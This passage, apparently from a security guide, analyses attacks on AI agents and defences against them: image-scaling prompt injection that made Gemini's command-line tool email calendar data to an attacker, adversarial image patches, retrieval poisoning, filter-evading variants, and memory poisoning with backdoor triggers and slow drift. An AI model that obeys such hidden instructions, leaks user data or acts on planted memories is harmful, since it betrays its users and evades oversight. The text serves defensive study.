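In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow that they examined, two widely used software libraries, the window stays the same size however much the image shrinks:

| Method | Window | Share used, shrinking by 4 | Share used, shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 × 1 | 6.25% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 × 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Bicubic | 4 × 4 | 100% | 25% |

Even when bicubic scaling uses every pixel, the attacker can focus changes on the few pixels with the largest weights. Quiring and colleagues hid one photograph inside another and asked 36 people what they saw. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures when scaling shrank the image by a factor of more than five in each direction.

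A third library, Pillow, widens its window as the image shrinks, except in nearest-neighbour mode. The attacker then has to change so many pixels to control the result that people in the study always noticed. Area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each block equally, also resists the attack. In the example above, it would produce a brightness of 188 instead of 10.

That still leaves a faint letter, 12 steps darker than its background. Quiring and colleagues found similar traces, which were too weak to make an image classifier detect the hidden object. But they did not test a model that reads text, and in Nagaraja and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4-turbo followed instructions about half the time when the letters were only 15 steps lighter than their background. Quiring and colleagues designed a filter that removes the traces by replacing each pixel the scaling would use with the median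 of its neighbours. In the example, that turns the 10 back into 200.

### The attack on Gemini

In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, from the security company Trail of Bits, showed that the old image-scaling technique could deliver prompt injections to commercial products. The attacks worked on Gemini's web interface and API, the Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and another company's AI product, Genspark.

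The researchers first had to find out how each product shrank images. They sent test pictures of checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, and identified the method from the resulting distortions. For bicubic scaling, they then chose a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels that carried the most weight. In the shrunken version, the adjusted parts of the dark areas turned red and the untouched parts formed black letters.

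In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to the Gemini command-line tool, which was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications. The model followed the instructions that appeared in the small version of the picture and used Zapier to email the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker.

Nobody had to approve the email because the researchers had used the default configuration for the Zapier connection, which set the Gemini command-line tool to trust every action Zapier offered. The tool also showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio did show one, but it was the large, harmless version.

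Trail of Bits published demonstrations without success rates, which show that the attack is possible on real products but not how reliable it is. The company recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If developers must transform an image, they should show the user what the model will receive. Text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action unless the user confirms it.

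A preview would not help the bracket buyer much, because he or she may never look at the supplier's photographs. A limit on image size works even if nobody looks at the images, but the company would have to reject some honest suppliers' files or ask for smaller ones.

### What has happened since

Google reportedly responded that the attack did not exploit a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user had to turn off safeguards first. This comes from a short news summary on AllMind, which is weak evidence of Google's exact position. Google's account and Trail of Bits' account are compatible if Google meant the default settings of its own tool and Trail of Bits meant those of the Zapier connection. The reported response covers only the unapproved email, not the difference between the two images.

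Neither Trail of Bits nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* mentions a fix. The weakness is in the software around the model, so a newer model would not necessarily remove it.

Zeeshan and Satti (2025) have since tried to automate the attack in *Chameleon*, which revises images in response to Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers. The paper reports success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of the method, but its abstract gives 84.5%, and the test used only 20 images. The success rates are also identical to the rates at which the model gave any unintended classification or response, so a "success" may mean only that the answer changed.

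Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used a different approach that does not require the attacker to know how a product shrinks images. They used an image generator to work the shapes of letters into detailed textures, such as woven fabric, dense leaves and reptile scales. They asked four commercial models what text was visible in the images. An attack counted as successful if a model did not report the instruction in the 512-pixel image but did report it in the shrunken version.

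The average success rate depended heavily on the final size:

| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Zhao and colleagues call the smallest size a stress test, and a company would have little reason to shrink a quotation so far that nobody could read the prices. The figures also measure whether a model reads the text, not whether it obeys it. When the researchers put the images on web pages, GPT-4o took an action relevant to the attack in 3.67% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 4.00%, compared with 1.67% and 2.33% for images from a simpler generator.

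The experiment does show a limit of the earlier repairs. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area scaling, and a median filter did no better. Averaging weakens a message that occupies a few isolated pixels, as in Trail of Bits' attack. In Zhao and colleagues' images, the letters are broad patterns of light and dark beneath a fine texture, so averaging probably removes the texture and leaves the letters. The result supports Trail of Bits' advice not to rely on finding the least vulnerable scaling method.

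### Scanning what the model receives

A scanner can avoid the whole problem by checking the image that reaches the model, after all resizing, cropping and compression. The software should then pass that same image to the model without changing it again. This way, the scanner also receives any instruction that appears only after the supplier's photograph is shrunk. The method works for both Trail of Bits' images and Zhao and colleagues' because it does not depend on how the attacker hid the words.

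A gateway that scans the quotation when it arrives cannot check *T*(*x*) if the agent's software shrinks the photograph weeks later. The company could run the scan after the software shrinks the photograph, or shrink the photograph on arrival and store only the small version. If the model receives both an overview and enlarged sections of the same picture, the scanner has to check each of them.

A company that uses a model over the internet has less control, since the provider may resize the image on its own servers. The company can shrink the image to a size the provider accepts unchanged, then scan and send that version. But it needs to know the provider's size limits, and shrinking a drawing may make its small print unreadable.

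When the final size is unknown, a scanner can try several. ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, compares the 512-pixel image with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three scaling methods. It rejects an image if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. On 70 attack images, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. Against an attacker who had one round of training to evade it, it reduced the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 images.

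ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 matching harmless images, but with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a company that checks 100,000 harmless images would get about 4,000 false alarms. The detector also has to examine ten versions of each image.

Comparing versions of an image provides evidence that reading the exact input alone does not. An honest supplier has little reason to send a photograph whose words appear only when it shrinks, so the mismatch is suspicious whatever the words say. PhantomLint uses white text as evidence in much the same way. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) also presents detectors for the manipulation itself. They reliably caught attacks that changed the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knew about the detectors, and performed strongly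 when only a small part changed.

A scanner that only reads *T*(*x*) still has the usual difficulties of reading and judging text in an image.

### Pictures that steer a model without words

An attacker can also alter an image so that it changes a model's output although it contains no writing at any size. Someone with a copy of the model can work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the probability of a particular reply, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat. In mathematical terms, the attacker has an image *x*, a user request *u* and a desired reply *y*, and looks for a change *δ* that makes

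*P*(*y* | *x* + *δ*, *u*)

as large as possible while no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. People see the same photograph as before, and OCR finds nothing.

*MIP against Agent* (2025) used images of this kind, which it calls malicious image patches, to hijack agents that operate a computer. In Scientific American's example, a user might see a picture of a favourite celebrity while the agent responds as if commanded to share personal data. Lukas Aichberger, the study's lead author, told the magazine that attackers need access to the language model inside the agent. Agents built on open-source models are therefore the most exposed. His team aimed for images that would work on several such models, so an attacker may not need to know which one a company has chosen.

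Even when such an image steers the model, it may not have the intended effect on the computer, as the *AgentHijack* tests showed.

The effect can carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 all described an altered photograph of a pizza as a scene with elephants. When an image of a waterbird was altered to resemble scissors, the models' descriptions shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. Because these examples were chosen, they do not show how often the attack works. They also show only how models describe a picture, not whether they obey a command. A wrong description could still harm the bracket buyer, who might ask the agent whether the parts in a photograph have the right number of holes.

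Making a commercial model take a specific harmful action this way seems much harder. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier image attacks in general were much less effective than text attacks at getting leading commercial models to do real harm. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) found that written instructions in an image worked better on large models than calculated pixel changes and took much less computing power. A supplier would therefore have little reason to use pixel changes unless the company already scanned images for text.

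The scanner and the model already have the same picture, and it contains no words to find, so scanning the exact model input does not fix this weakness. Quiring and colleagues say their defences worked because image scaling has a simple, well-defined structure, which let them identify every pixel that mattered. A vision-language model has no comparably simple structure, so a developer cannot list the pixels that might change its reply and restore them before the model processes the image.

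## How can poisoned passages steer answers after a clean scan?

A supplier can change an agent's answers with a false statement, provided the system retrieves it in response to a buyer's question. The attack needs no hidden text, instructions or altered images. Researchers call this retrieval poisoning or knowledge poisoning.

Suppose the bracket supplier expects a buyer to ask, "Which brackets last longest outdoors?" The quotation says that independent tests found rival brackets rusting through within a year. No such tests took place, but an agent that believes the claim will recommend the supplier.

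### Getting fetched and being believed

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an attack. The retrieval condition is that the poisoned passage ranks among the top *k* passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the passage, once retrieved, moves the model towards the attacker's answer.

The ranking depends on how similar the embedding of the question *Q* is to the embedding of each stored passage *T*. A common measure is the dot product:

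*S*(*Q*, *T*) = *f*(*Q*) · *f*(*T*)

The system multiplies the two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the buyer's question has the embedding (0.80, 0.60), the scores might be:

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's false claim, with the question as a heading | (0.70, 0.70) | 0.98 |
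| A rival's rust test | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| The company's own maintenance report | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Supplier's false claim, without the heading | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| Holiday calendar | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

Suppose the system fetches the top two passages. Without the heading, the false claim ranks third, behind the rust test and the maintenance report, so the model doesn't receive it. Adding the heading moves the claim to first place and pushes out the maintenance report. Question headings are normal in sales brochures, so a scanner has little reason to flag this one.

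The EchoLeak email got fetched by covering many topics, but a supplier who can guess the question needs only one.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on a database of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. They chose 100 questions and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. GPT-4 then wrote five passages of about 30 words each to support each wrong answer. The researchers put the target question in front of each passage and added the passages to the database. They assumed an attacker who could not read the database, query the model or inspect the software that ranks passages.

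The system fetched five passages for each question and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, although the collection of more than 2.5 million passages contained only five poisoned ones per question.

The researchers also tried other kinds of passage, which shows why an attacker needs to meet both conditions:

| Content of the five passages | Share fetched | Attack success |
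|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the wrong answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

The system always fetched text containing only the question, but that text had no false claim that could change the model's answer. Text containing only the false statement worked well when the system fetched it, which happened about half the time. On HotpotQA, another collection of questions, the system fetched the false statement alone 99% of the time, and the attack always succeeded.

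A company would probably not notice the attack in routine use or when testing its agent on a sample of ordinary questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the system fetched a poisoned passage for only 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

The headline figure slightly overstates the attack's success rate, because Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the wrong answer as a success. In one case, GPT-4 gave the wrong answer as true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one. When people checked the replies, GPT-4's rate fell from 97% to 92%.

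The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question, which a supplier would not. But the attack still worked 87% of the time after the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions.

### Fewer passages and newer models

In the main experiment, poisoned passages could take all five places, so the model often received no unpoisoned passages. A supplier may place only one. Zou and colleagues tested this case by controlling how many of the five passages were poisoned. With one poisoned passage, the model gave the attacker's answer 48% of the time; with two, 76%; and with three, 84%.

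Several later attacks need only one poisoned document per question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports higher success rates than earlier attacks, and *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports higher rates, across six models.

*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes how a single document can compete with honest ones by presenting a false answer as news. The document acknowledges the previously accepted answer, invents an event that changed it, and attributes the new answer to supposed authorities. For example, the bracket supplier could admit that a rival's brackets once passed a rust test, then claim that the rival has since switched to a cheaper coating. The genuine test would look out of date, and the agent would have no contradiction to resolve. The experiments used four small models and samples of the databases, so they are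 weak evidence about a large system.

In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on the full Wikipedia databases. They used a stricter measure, which counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the attacker's answer and left out the correct one. Without a defence, the original PoisonedRAG method still worked on 89–91% of the HotpotQA questions. They used 100 questions from each collection. They tested no proprietary models, so leading commercial models might do better.

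A stronger model may reject a false claim about a famous person because it contradicts the model's training data, but that data doesn't cover how long a small supplier's brackets last. Companies use retrieval to supply private facts that are missing from the training data, so an agent that rejected every unfamiliar claim would be useless for purchasing.

### Nothing for a classifier to detect

One of Zou and colleagues' example passages states that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI. The passage is false but reads like ordinary business news. Like the misleading spreadsheets that Li tested, it contains no instruction for an injection classifier to detect.

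Zou and colleagues also tried filtering by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Garbled or unnatural text tends to score high. But the poisoned passages, written by GPT-4, were fluent, and any threshold that caught most of them also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

Removing exact duplicates made no difference, because GPT-4 had worded each passage differently. Fetching more passages helped, but the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions when the system fetched 50 passages, about 10% of them poisoned. The model also had to process ten times as many passages per question.

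To block the supplier's claim at the gateway, a scanner would need evidence that the rust tests never took place. It could compare the claim with the company's records, but a company with reliable records on every such claim would have less need to read the quotation.

### Harmless pieces that combine

A scanner usually checks one file at a time, while a model may read passages from several files together. Suppose the supplier claims in one document that brackets without a certain coating fail outdoors, and in another, sent a month later, that no other supplier uses that coating. Each claim looks like ordinary marketing, but an agent that combines them may rule out every rival, even if both are false.

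*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would combine pieces of a malicious instruction. The seven models tested had access to email, GitHub or the workplace chat service Slack. The attacker tried to make the agent leak data, delete something or damage someone's reputation. No single piece contained the whole instruction, but other text in the retrieved material prompted the agent to put the pieces together.

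When the pieces arrived in separate tool outputs, the attacks succeeded 40.7% or 47.6% of the time on average, depending on how much other text surrounded the pieces. The success rate varied widely by model. With more surrounding text, it was 96.3% for Ministral 3 14B, 77.8% for GPT-5.1, 3.7% for Qwen 3.6 27B and zero for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Lee and colleagues also took attacks that had worked with both pieces in the same content and tested them with pieces removed. The text that prompted the agent to combine the pieces never worked alone. With only one piece added, it worked in 0–29.3% of cases, depending on the model and the setting, so the attacks mostly needed both pieces to succeed.

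These attacks would be harder to carry out against a real company, because the attacker in the experiment could run the target agent up to 129 times while refining an attack. The version with separate tool outputs also repeated each piece and encouraged the agent to remember related information. A classifier might flag that extra text, since it addresses the agent directly. An attacker planting two false marketing claims would not need such text, but the experiment did not test whether agents combine false claims as readily as pieces of an instruction. Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to later work.

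Checking every combination in advance is impractical. A store of 100,000 passages contains

100,000 × 99,999 / 2 ≈ 5 billion

pairs, and far more groups of five. A check after retrieval has to examine only the group that the system has actually fetched. But the checker then has to see the connection that the agent's model would make.

### Pages that change after the scan

A scan covers only the version of a page that the scanner read. Many companies connect their agents to shared drives, internal wikis and public websites, where the text can change at any time.

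If the system answers from a copy of the page saved at ingestion, a later edit has no effect until the system reads the page again. With nightly updates, a change made on Tuesday afternoon can affect an answer on Wednesday. If the company scans pages only when it first connects them, the scanner never checks the new text.

The evidence for this weakness mostly concerns whether attackers could exploit it. Zou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues, which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Even a closely watched public site can therefore be exposed, but the estimate does not show that attackers have exploited the time between a scan and an update, or how exposed a private wiki with fewer editors would be.

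According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), poisoned content in a store can influence many questions and sessions because it stays there until someone removes it.

A company can detect changes by storing a hash of each page, a short fingerprint that changes when the text does. The system computes the hash again at each update and sends any page whose hash has changed back to the scanner. Scanning on a fixed schedule is simpler, but with a weekly scan, a change made at a random moment would go unchecked for three and a half days on average.

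Rescanning helps only against content that the scanner can detect. A second scan should find a command added to a shared page in white text, but it will probably miss the change if someone raises a bracket's load rating from 200 kilograms to 400.

### Answering from each passage separately

Some defences limit a poisoned passage's influence on the answer even if it reaches the store. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that divides the fetched passages into groups, often of one passage each, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers.

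The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the buyer's system fetches five passages, one of them poisoned, and the other four favour a rival's brackets. The model answers the question five times, using a different passage each time, and the rival wins four votes to one. The false claim can change only the answer based on the poisoned passage, however persuasive it is.

If three of the five passages are poisoned, the supplier wins the vote three to two every time. Voting is then worse than letting the model read all five passages together. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, models that did so with three poisoned passages still avoided the attacker's answer in 16% of cases.

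Xiang and colleagues use the vote count to prove when an attack must fail. Let *h* be the number of honest passages that produce the correct answer, *r* the number that produce the most common wrong answer, and *m* the number of poisoned passages. The correct answer is certain to win when

*h* − *r* > *m*.

With one poisoned passage, the margin among the honest ones is 4 − 0 = 4, which is more than 1. With three, the margin is 2 − 0 = 2, which is less than 3, so there is no guarantee.

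The number of useful honest passages matters more than the total. A fact may appear on several Wikipedia pages, but a company may have only one test report on a particular bracket. If that report is the only honest passage that covers rust, a single poisoned passage can tie the vote. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method based only on the passages can work reliably unless the useful honest ones outnumber the malicious ones.

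Answers are also hard to count as votes because different wordings, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords alone. When ten passages each produce an answer, the default settings for short questions keep only keywords that appear in at least two answers, so one poisoned passage can't add a new word to the final answer by itself.

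Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on older models, mainly with one malicious passage among ten. Without an attack, it answered 71% of a set of news questions correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

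The main drawback is the number of model calls. With ten passages in separate groups, the keyword version makes ten calls for the separate answers and one for the final answer, while an ordinary system makes one. A company with 200 questions a day would make 2,200 calls instead of 200, though most of them would be short.

Separating the passages also makes some legitimate questions harder to answer. A buyer who asks for the cheapest of three quotations needs an answer that compares all three. Separation should also make it harder for an attacker to combine harmless-looking pieces, as long as the pieces end up in different groups and the final step does not bring them back together.

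RobustRAG was not designed for a majority of poisoned passages, and it did much less well when the attacker could fill every retrieval slot. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the system fetched five passages per question and the attacker could supply five poisoned ones. PoisonedRAG succeeded 68% of the time on average against RobustRAG's keyword version, compared with 90% without a defence. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer defence with provable guarantees, also uses a minority of poisoned passages in its default test, one in eight.

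### Filtering passages that look alike

An attacker who writes five passages to support the same answer tends to repeat ideas and phrases, so the passages' embeddings are close together even if no two are identical. A filter can group the fetched passages by similarity and remove a suspiciously tight cluster.

Two defences that use clusters, TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, worked very well against PoisonedRAG in Chen and colleagues' tests. The researchers then designed an attack to get past such filters. They wrote the supporting passages in different styles, limited the wording they shared, and used one of the five to cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The table shows average attack success on HotpotQA across the three models, when the attacker knew nothing about the software that ranks passages:

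| Defence | How it treats the fetched passages | PoisonedRAG | Varied passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives them all to the model | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG | Removes clusters and has the model assess the rest | 2.3% | 29.0% |
| SeCon-RAG | Removes clusters and checks for conflicts | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| RAGuard | Removes unnatural text and passages too similar to the question | 5.7% | 63.7% |
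| RobustRAG | Answers separately and combines keywords | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Selects consistent passages, weighted by reliability | 92.7% | 92.3% |

The filters that worked best against PoisonedRAG lost the most effectiveness when the poisoned passages varied in wording. When Chen and colleagues removed their limits on shared wording in a separate test with one model, the share of poisoned passages that survived the cluster filter fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. With no defence in place, the attack was just as effective without those limits, so the variety mainly helped passages get past the filter.

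Cluster filters still cut the varied attack's success rate from about 91% to under 30%. An attacker with access to the ranking software's internals did better, succeeding 36% of the time against TrustRAG and 38% against SeCon-RAG.

A low attack success rate does not mean that the system gave the right answer. If all five passages are poisoned and the filter removes them all, the model has no retrieved text to use. It may still be able to answer a Wikipedia question from its training, but that training did not cover the company's brackets, so the best it can do for a question about them is reply that it has no answer.

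Legitimate business documents can also look alike. A company may store six monthly versions of the same price list, or several replies that quote the same email. A cluster filter could mistake them for an attack and remove the passages the buyer needs.

### Giving some sources more weight

Voting and clustering treat every passage as equally trustworthy unless the text gives a reason not to. But a company usually also knows where each passage came from. For example, it may know that it wrote a maintenance report itself and that a quotation came from a supplier it had never dealt with.

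The system could multiply each passage's similarity score by a trust score. For example, the company might give its own reports a trust score of 1.0, established suppliers 0.5 and new suppliers 0.3. In the earlier ranking, the maintenance report would then score 0.94 × 1.0 = 0.94, the rival's rust test 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48, and the new supplier's claim 0.98 × 0.3 ≈ 0.29. The false claim would drop from first place to third, so the system would fetch the two genuine passages.

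Trust scores could also change the result of the five-passage vote. The three poisoned passages from the new supplier would have a combined weight of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so the maintenance report and the rival's test would outvote them with a combined weight of 1.5. Allowing only one vote per source would have a similar effect, unless the supplier sent documents under several names.

ReliabilityRAG applies a related idea. It maps which fetched passages contradict each other, then selects a consistent set that favours the more reliable ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it did no better than no defence, probably because the poisoned passages could take all five places, leaving no reliable passage to favour. A system that considers trust only after retrieval can't recover a reliable document it never fetched, so trust has to affect the ranking itself.

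The result therefore provides little evidence about a company that ranks by known source, and other evidence is scarce. *ToxicRAG* leaves defences based on provenance (the record of where content came from) to future work.

Xiang and colleagues chose not to base trust scores on search rankings or timestamps, because attackers can manipulate both. A letterhead is also unreliable, since the supplier writes it. The score has to come from something outside the text, such as the account that uploaded the file. Even then, someone with permission to edit the company's wiki could add a false statement that gets the highest trust score.

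Ranking by source can also hurt honest newcomers. The new supplier's quotation would get the same low score even if every word in it were true, and the buyer might never see the best offer. One trust score per source is too crude, because the quotation is the best available evidence of the supplier's own prices but poor evidence of how quickly a rival's brackets rust. A system would need to consider what each passage is about as well as who wrote it.

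## How can an attack live on in an agent's memory?

Ranking by source works only while the system has a record of where a passage came from. That record can be lost when an agent reads a supplier's file and writes a note about it, because the note is the agent's own text. If the note repeats something false, the agent may rely on it in later sessions, even after the company has deleted the file. Researchers call this memory poisoning.

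### What agents store

According to Microsoft (2026), assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot save facts about the user, including preferences, recurring tasks and standing instructions. Some agents also summarise each session so they can resume the work later. Others keep examples of past tasks and the steps they took, and consult them when a similar task comes up. The purchasing agent might store a buyer's preference for galvanised steel, a summary of Monday's comparison of three quotations, and a record of how it placed last month's order.

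In ChatGPT, the model itself decides what to save and calls a memory tool. Other systems use a separate program, such as Mem0, which reads the conversation and picks out what to keep. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, point out that such a program runs in the background, so the system has already taken in any malicious text by the time the program starts.

### From a quotation to a shortlist

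Suppose the bracket supplier's quotation falsely says that the company's engineers have chosen it as their preferred supplier for outdoor brackets. The scanner at the mail gateway can read the sentence but would probably not flag it, since suppliers often mention such approvals.

On Monday, the agent compares the quotations and saves a note that the engineers prefer this supplier for outdoor brackets. The gateway scanner never receives the note. A scanner that checked the agent's memory would find one short statement in the agent's usual style, with nothing to show that it began as a sales claim.

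For three months, nobody asks about outdoor brackets and the note has no effect. Someone deletes the quotation in a routine clear-out, so a scan of all the company's files would now find nothing.

Then another buyer asks for a shortlist. The system fetches the note, and the agent ranks the supplier first and leaves out two rivals. The buyer sees what looks like the company's own knowledge. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco security researcher Idan Habler calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted information "trust laundering" and says it is very hard to trace.

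### How often each step works

For the attack to succeed, the agent has to save the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it. If *w* is the share of attempts in which the agent saves the memory, *r* the share of saved memories that it retrieves, and *u* the share of retrieved memories that it acts on, the attack works in a share

*w* × *r* × *u*

of attempts. With rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, that is about 50%.

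Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps with an attacker who could alter a document but not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. They paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and computer code, with false memories for the assistant to save. One language model wrote a reusable passage to get the memories saved, and another explained why each version failed so the first could improve it. The passage is an instruction, so an injection classifier might catch it in the document.

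GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving 15 of the 200 false memories about how an agent should act, such as where to upload files.

The researchers then removed the document and started a new conversation or a new task in a simulated version of OpenClaw. When a separate program managed the memory, the attack succeeded through all three steps and produced the intended behaviour in 41.0–73.9% of the conversations. For agent tasks related to the planted memory, the highest rate was 66%. These combined figures are the safest to rely on, because the paper describes the same 60–89% range in one place as how often agents acted on a retrieved memory and in another as how often they retrieved it.

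A saved memory can also do harm repeatedly. If each relevant request has a probability *p* of going wrong while the memory is in place, *n* such requests produce *np* bad answers on average. With a 50% probability and 40 requests about outdoor brackets, one quotation would distort 20 answers on average.

Some published attacks would probably succeed less often against real products than reported. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that several earlier studies assumed an agent would store the attacker's text directly, whereas many systems first select what to keep and then rewrite it, which can remove the part the attack depends on. The paper's own attack disguises its trigger as a name, because models tend to copy names exactly when they rewrite text.

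### Demonstrations on real products

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server, even in new conversations. OpenAI closed the channel the app used to send the data, but outside content could still get ChatGPT to save false memories.

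Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, later attacked the session summaries of an agent built with Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents. According to AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, the agent read a compromised web page, and the page's instructions ended up in its long-term memory. The software then put those instructions into the prompts for later conversations, and the agent leaked the conversation history without the user's knowledge.

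The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), describes this as a problem for any system in which unchecked content can influence stored memory, not just Amazon's service. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

Habler's team at Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and called the method MemoryTrap. One poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, other users and the helper agents Claude Code starts for parts of a task. The weakness has since been fixed.

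eTAMP, an attack published in April 2026, targets agents that browse the web. AlgeriaTech reports that an agent could pick up a false memory from a manipulated product page and later act on it at a different website. Agents were up to eight times more susceptible when clicks failed or text came out garbled. A company that scans only incoming files would not check the product page.

### Poisoning memory by asking questions

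An attacker may not need a web page or document to poison an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong et al., 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of a shared agent. The agent saves each question with the steps it took to answer it, and uses these records as examples for later questions.

The attacker asks a normal question and adds guidance that leads the agent to include a false step in its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the guidance each time, until the agent makes the same mistake without any guidance. The agent's memory now contains an ordinary-looking question with a faulty solution. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves this example and may copy the mistake.

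Suppose the manufacturing company lets suppliers use the purchasing agent to ask about orders, and the agent learns from all its users. The bracket supplier could teach it a faulty way to compare delivery times, and the agent would then use that method when helping the company's buyers. The document scanner would have nothing to inspect, since the supplier would have sent only questions.

Earlier attacks on stored examples needed more access. *AgentPoison* (2024) planted a few malicious examples that an agent would retrieve when a request contained a particular trigger. In one case, the example told a self-driving agent to stop suddenly. The attacker needed direct write access to the memory, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with health records. *MemoryGraft* (2025) showed that poisoned examples can also have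 a lasting effect without a trigger.

The MINJA attack put false records into memory more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's later behaviour more than 70% of the time, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. The tests used three fairly small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. TechRadar adds that the health-record study describes the conditions as idealised, and that researchers know little about how well such attacks work in realistic systems.

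### Why step-by-step checks miss delayed attacks

An agent that reads a suspicious file may save something to its memory that will matter only when a particular request arrives. A company that tests the agent by giving it the file and watching what it does next could therefore see normal behavior and wrongly conclude that the file is safe.

In a study published in the journal IEEE Access, researchers simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks to examine this problem. One of the researchers, from the University of Regina, describes the work in an article on the technology site Stuff. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The team tracked the agent's behaviour over time as well as whether each attack succeeded.

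Backdoor triggers and slow drift were especially likely to escape checks that covered one step at a time. With a backdoor trigger, the agent behaves normally until it receives the request that activates the trigger. The article's example is a line in an employee's notebook that marks one person's requests as already approved, which has no effect until that person asks for something.

With slow drift, the agent's behaviour changes gradually, so no single step looks alarming. Suppose the purchasing agent remembers that orders below $5,000 need no approval, and a check flags any change to that limit of more than 10%. An attacker who gets the agent to raise it by 9% eight times never triggers the check, but the limit becomes

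5,000 × 1.09⁸ ≈ $9,963.

A comparison with the original limit would reveal the change, but only if the company has kept a record of it.

Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they eventually succeeded. A tester who stopped when the agent seemed to recover would have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers therefore recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. An attack that waits until the thirtieth session takes at least 30 sessions to test, which is much slower than testing one prompt.

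The study cannot show how common these attacks are, as iXBT also notes. The researchers built the attacks themselves, so the number of slow-drift cases reflects their choices and not what criminals do. A simulation also cannot show how often a company's agent would encounter such an attack or an employee would notice it first.

### Are people using these attacks?

Memory poisoning is still mainly something security researchers demonstrate, which gives organisations time to prepare, according to David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia. He was speaking to IT Pro in late 2026 for *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* He expects attackers to use it to stay in a system unnoticed, because a false memory persists without a malicious program running.

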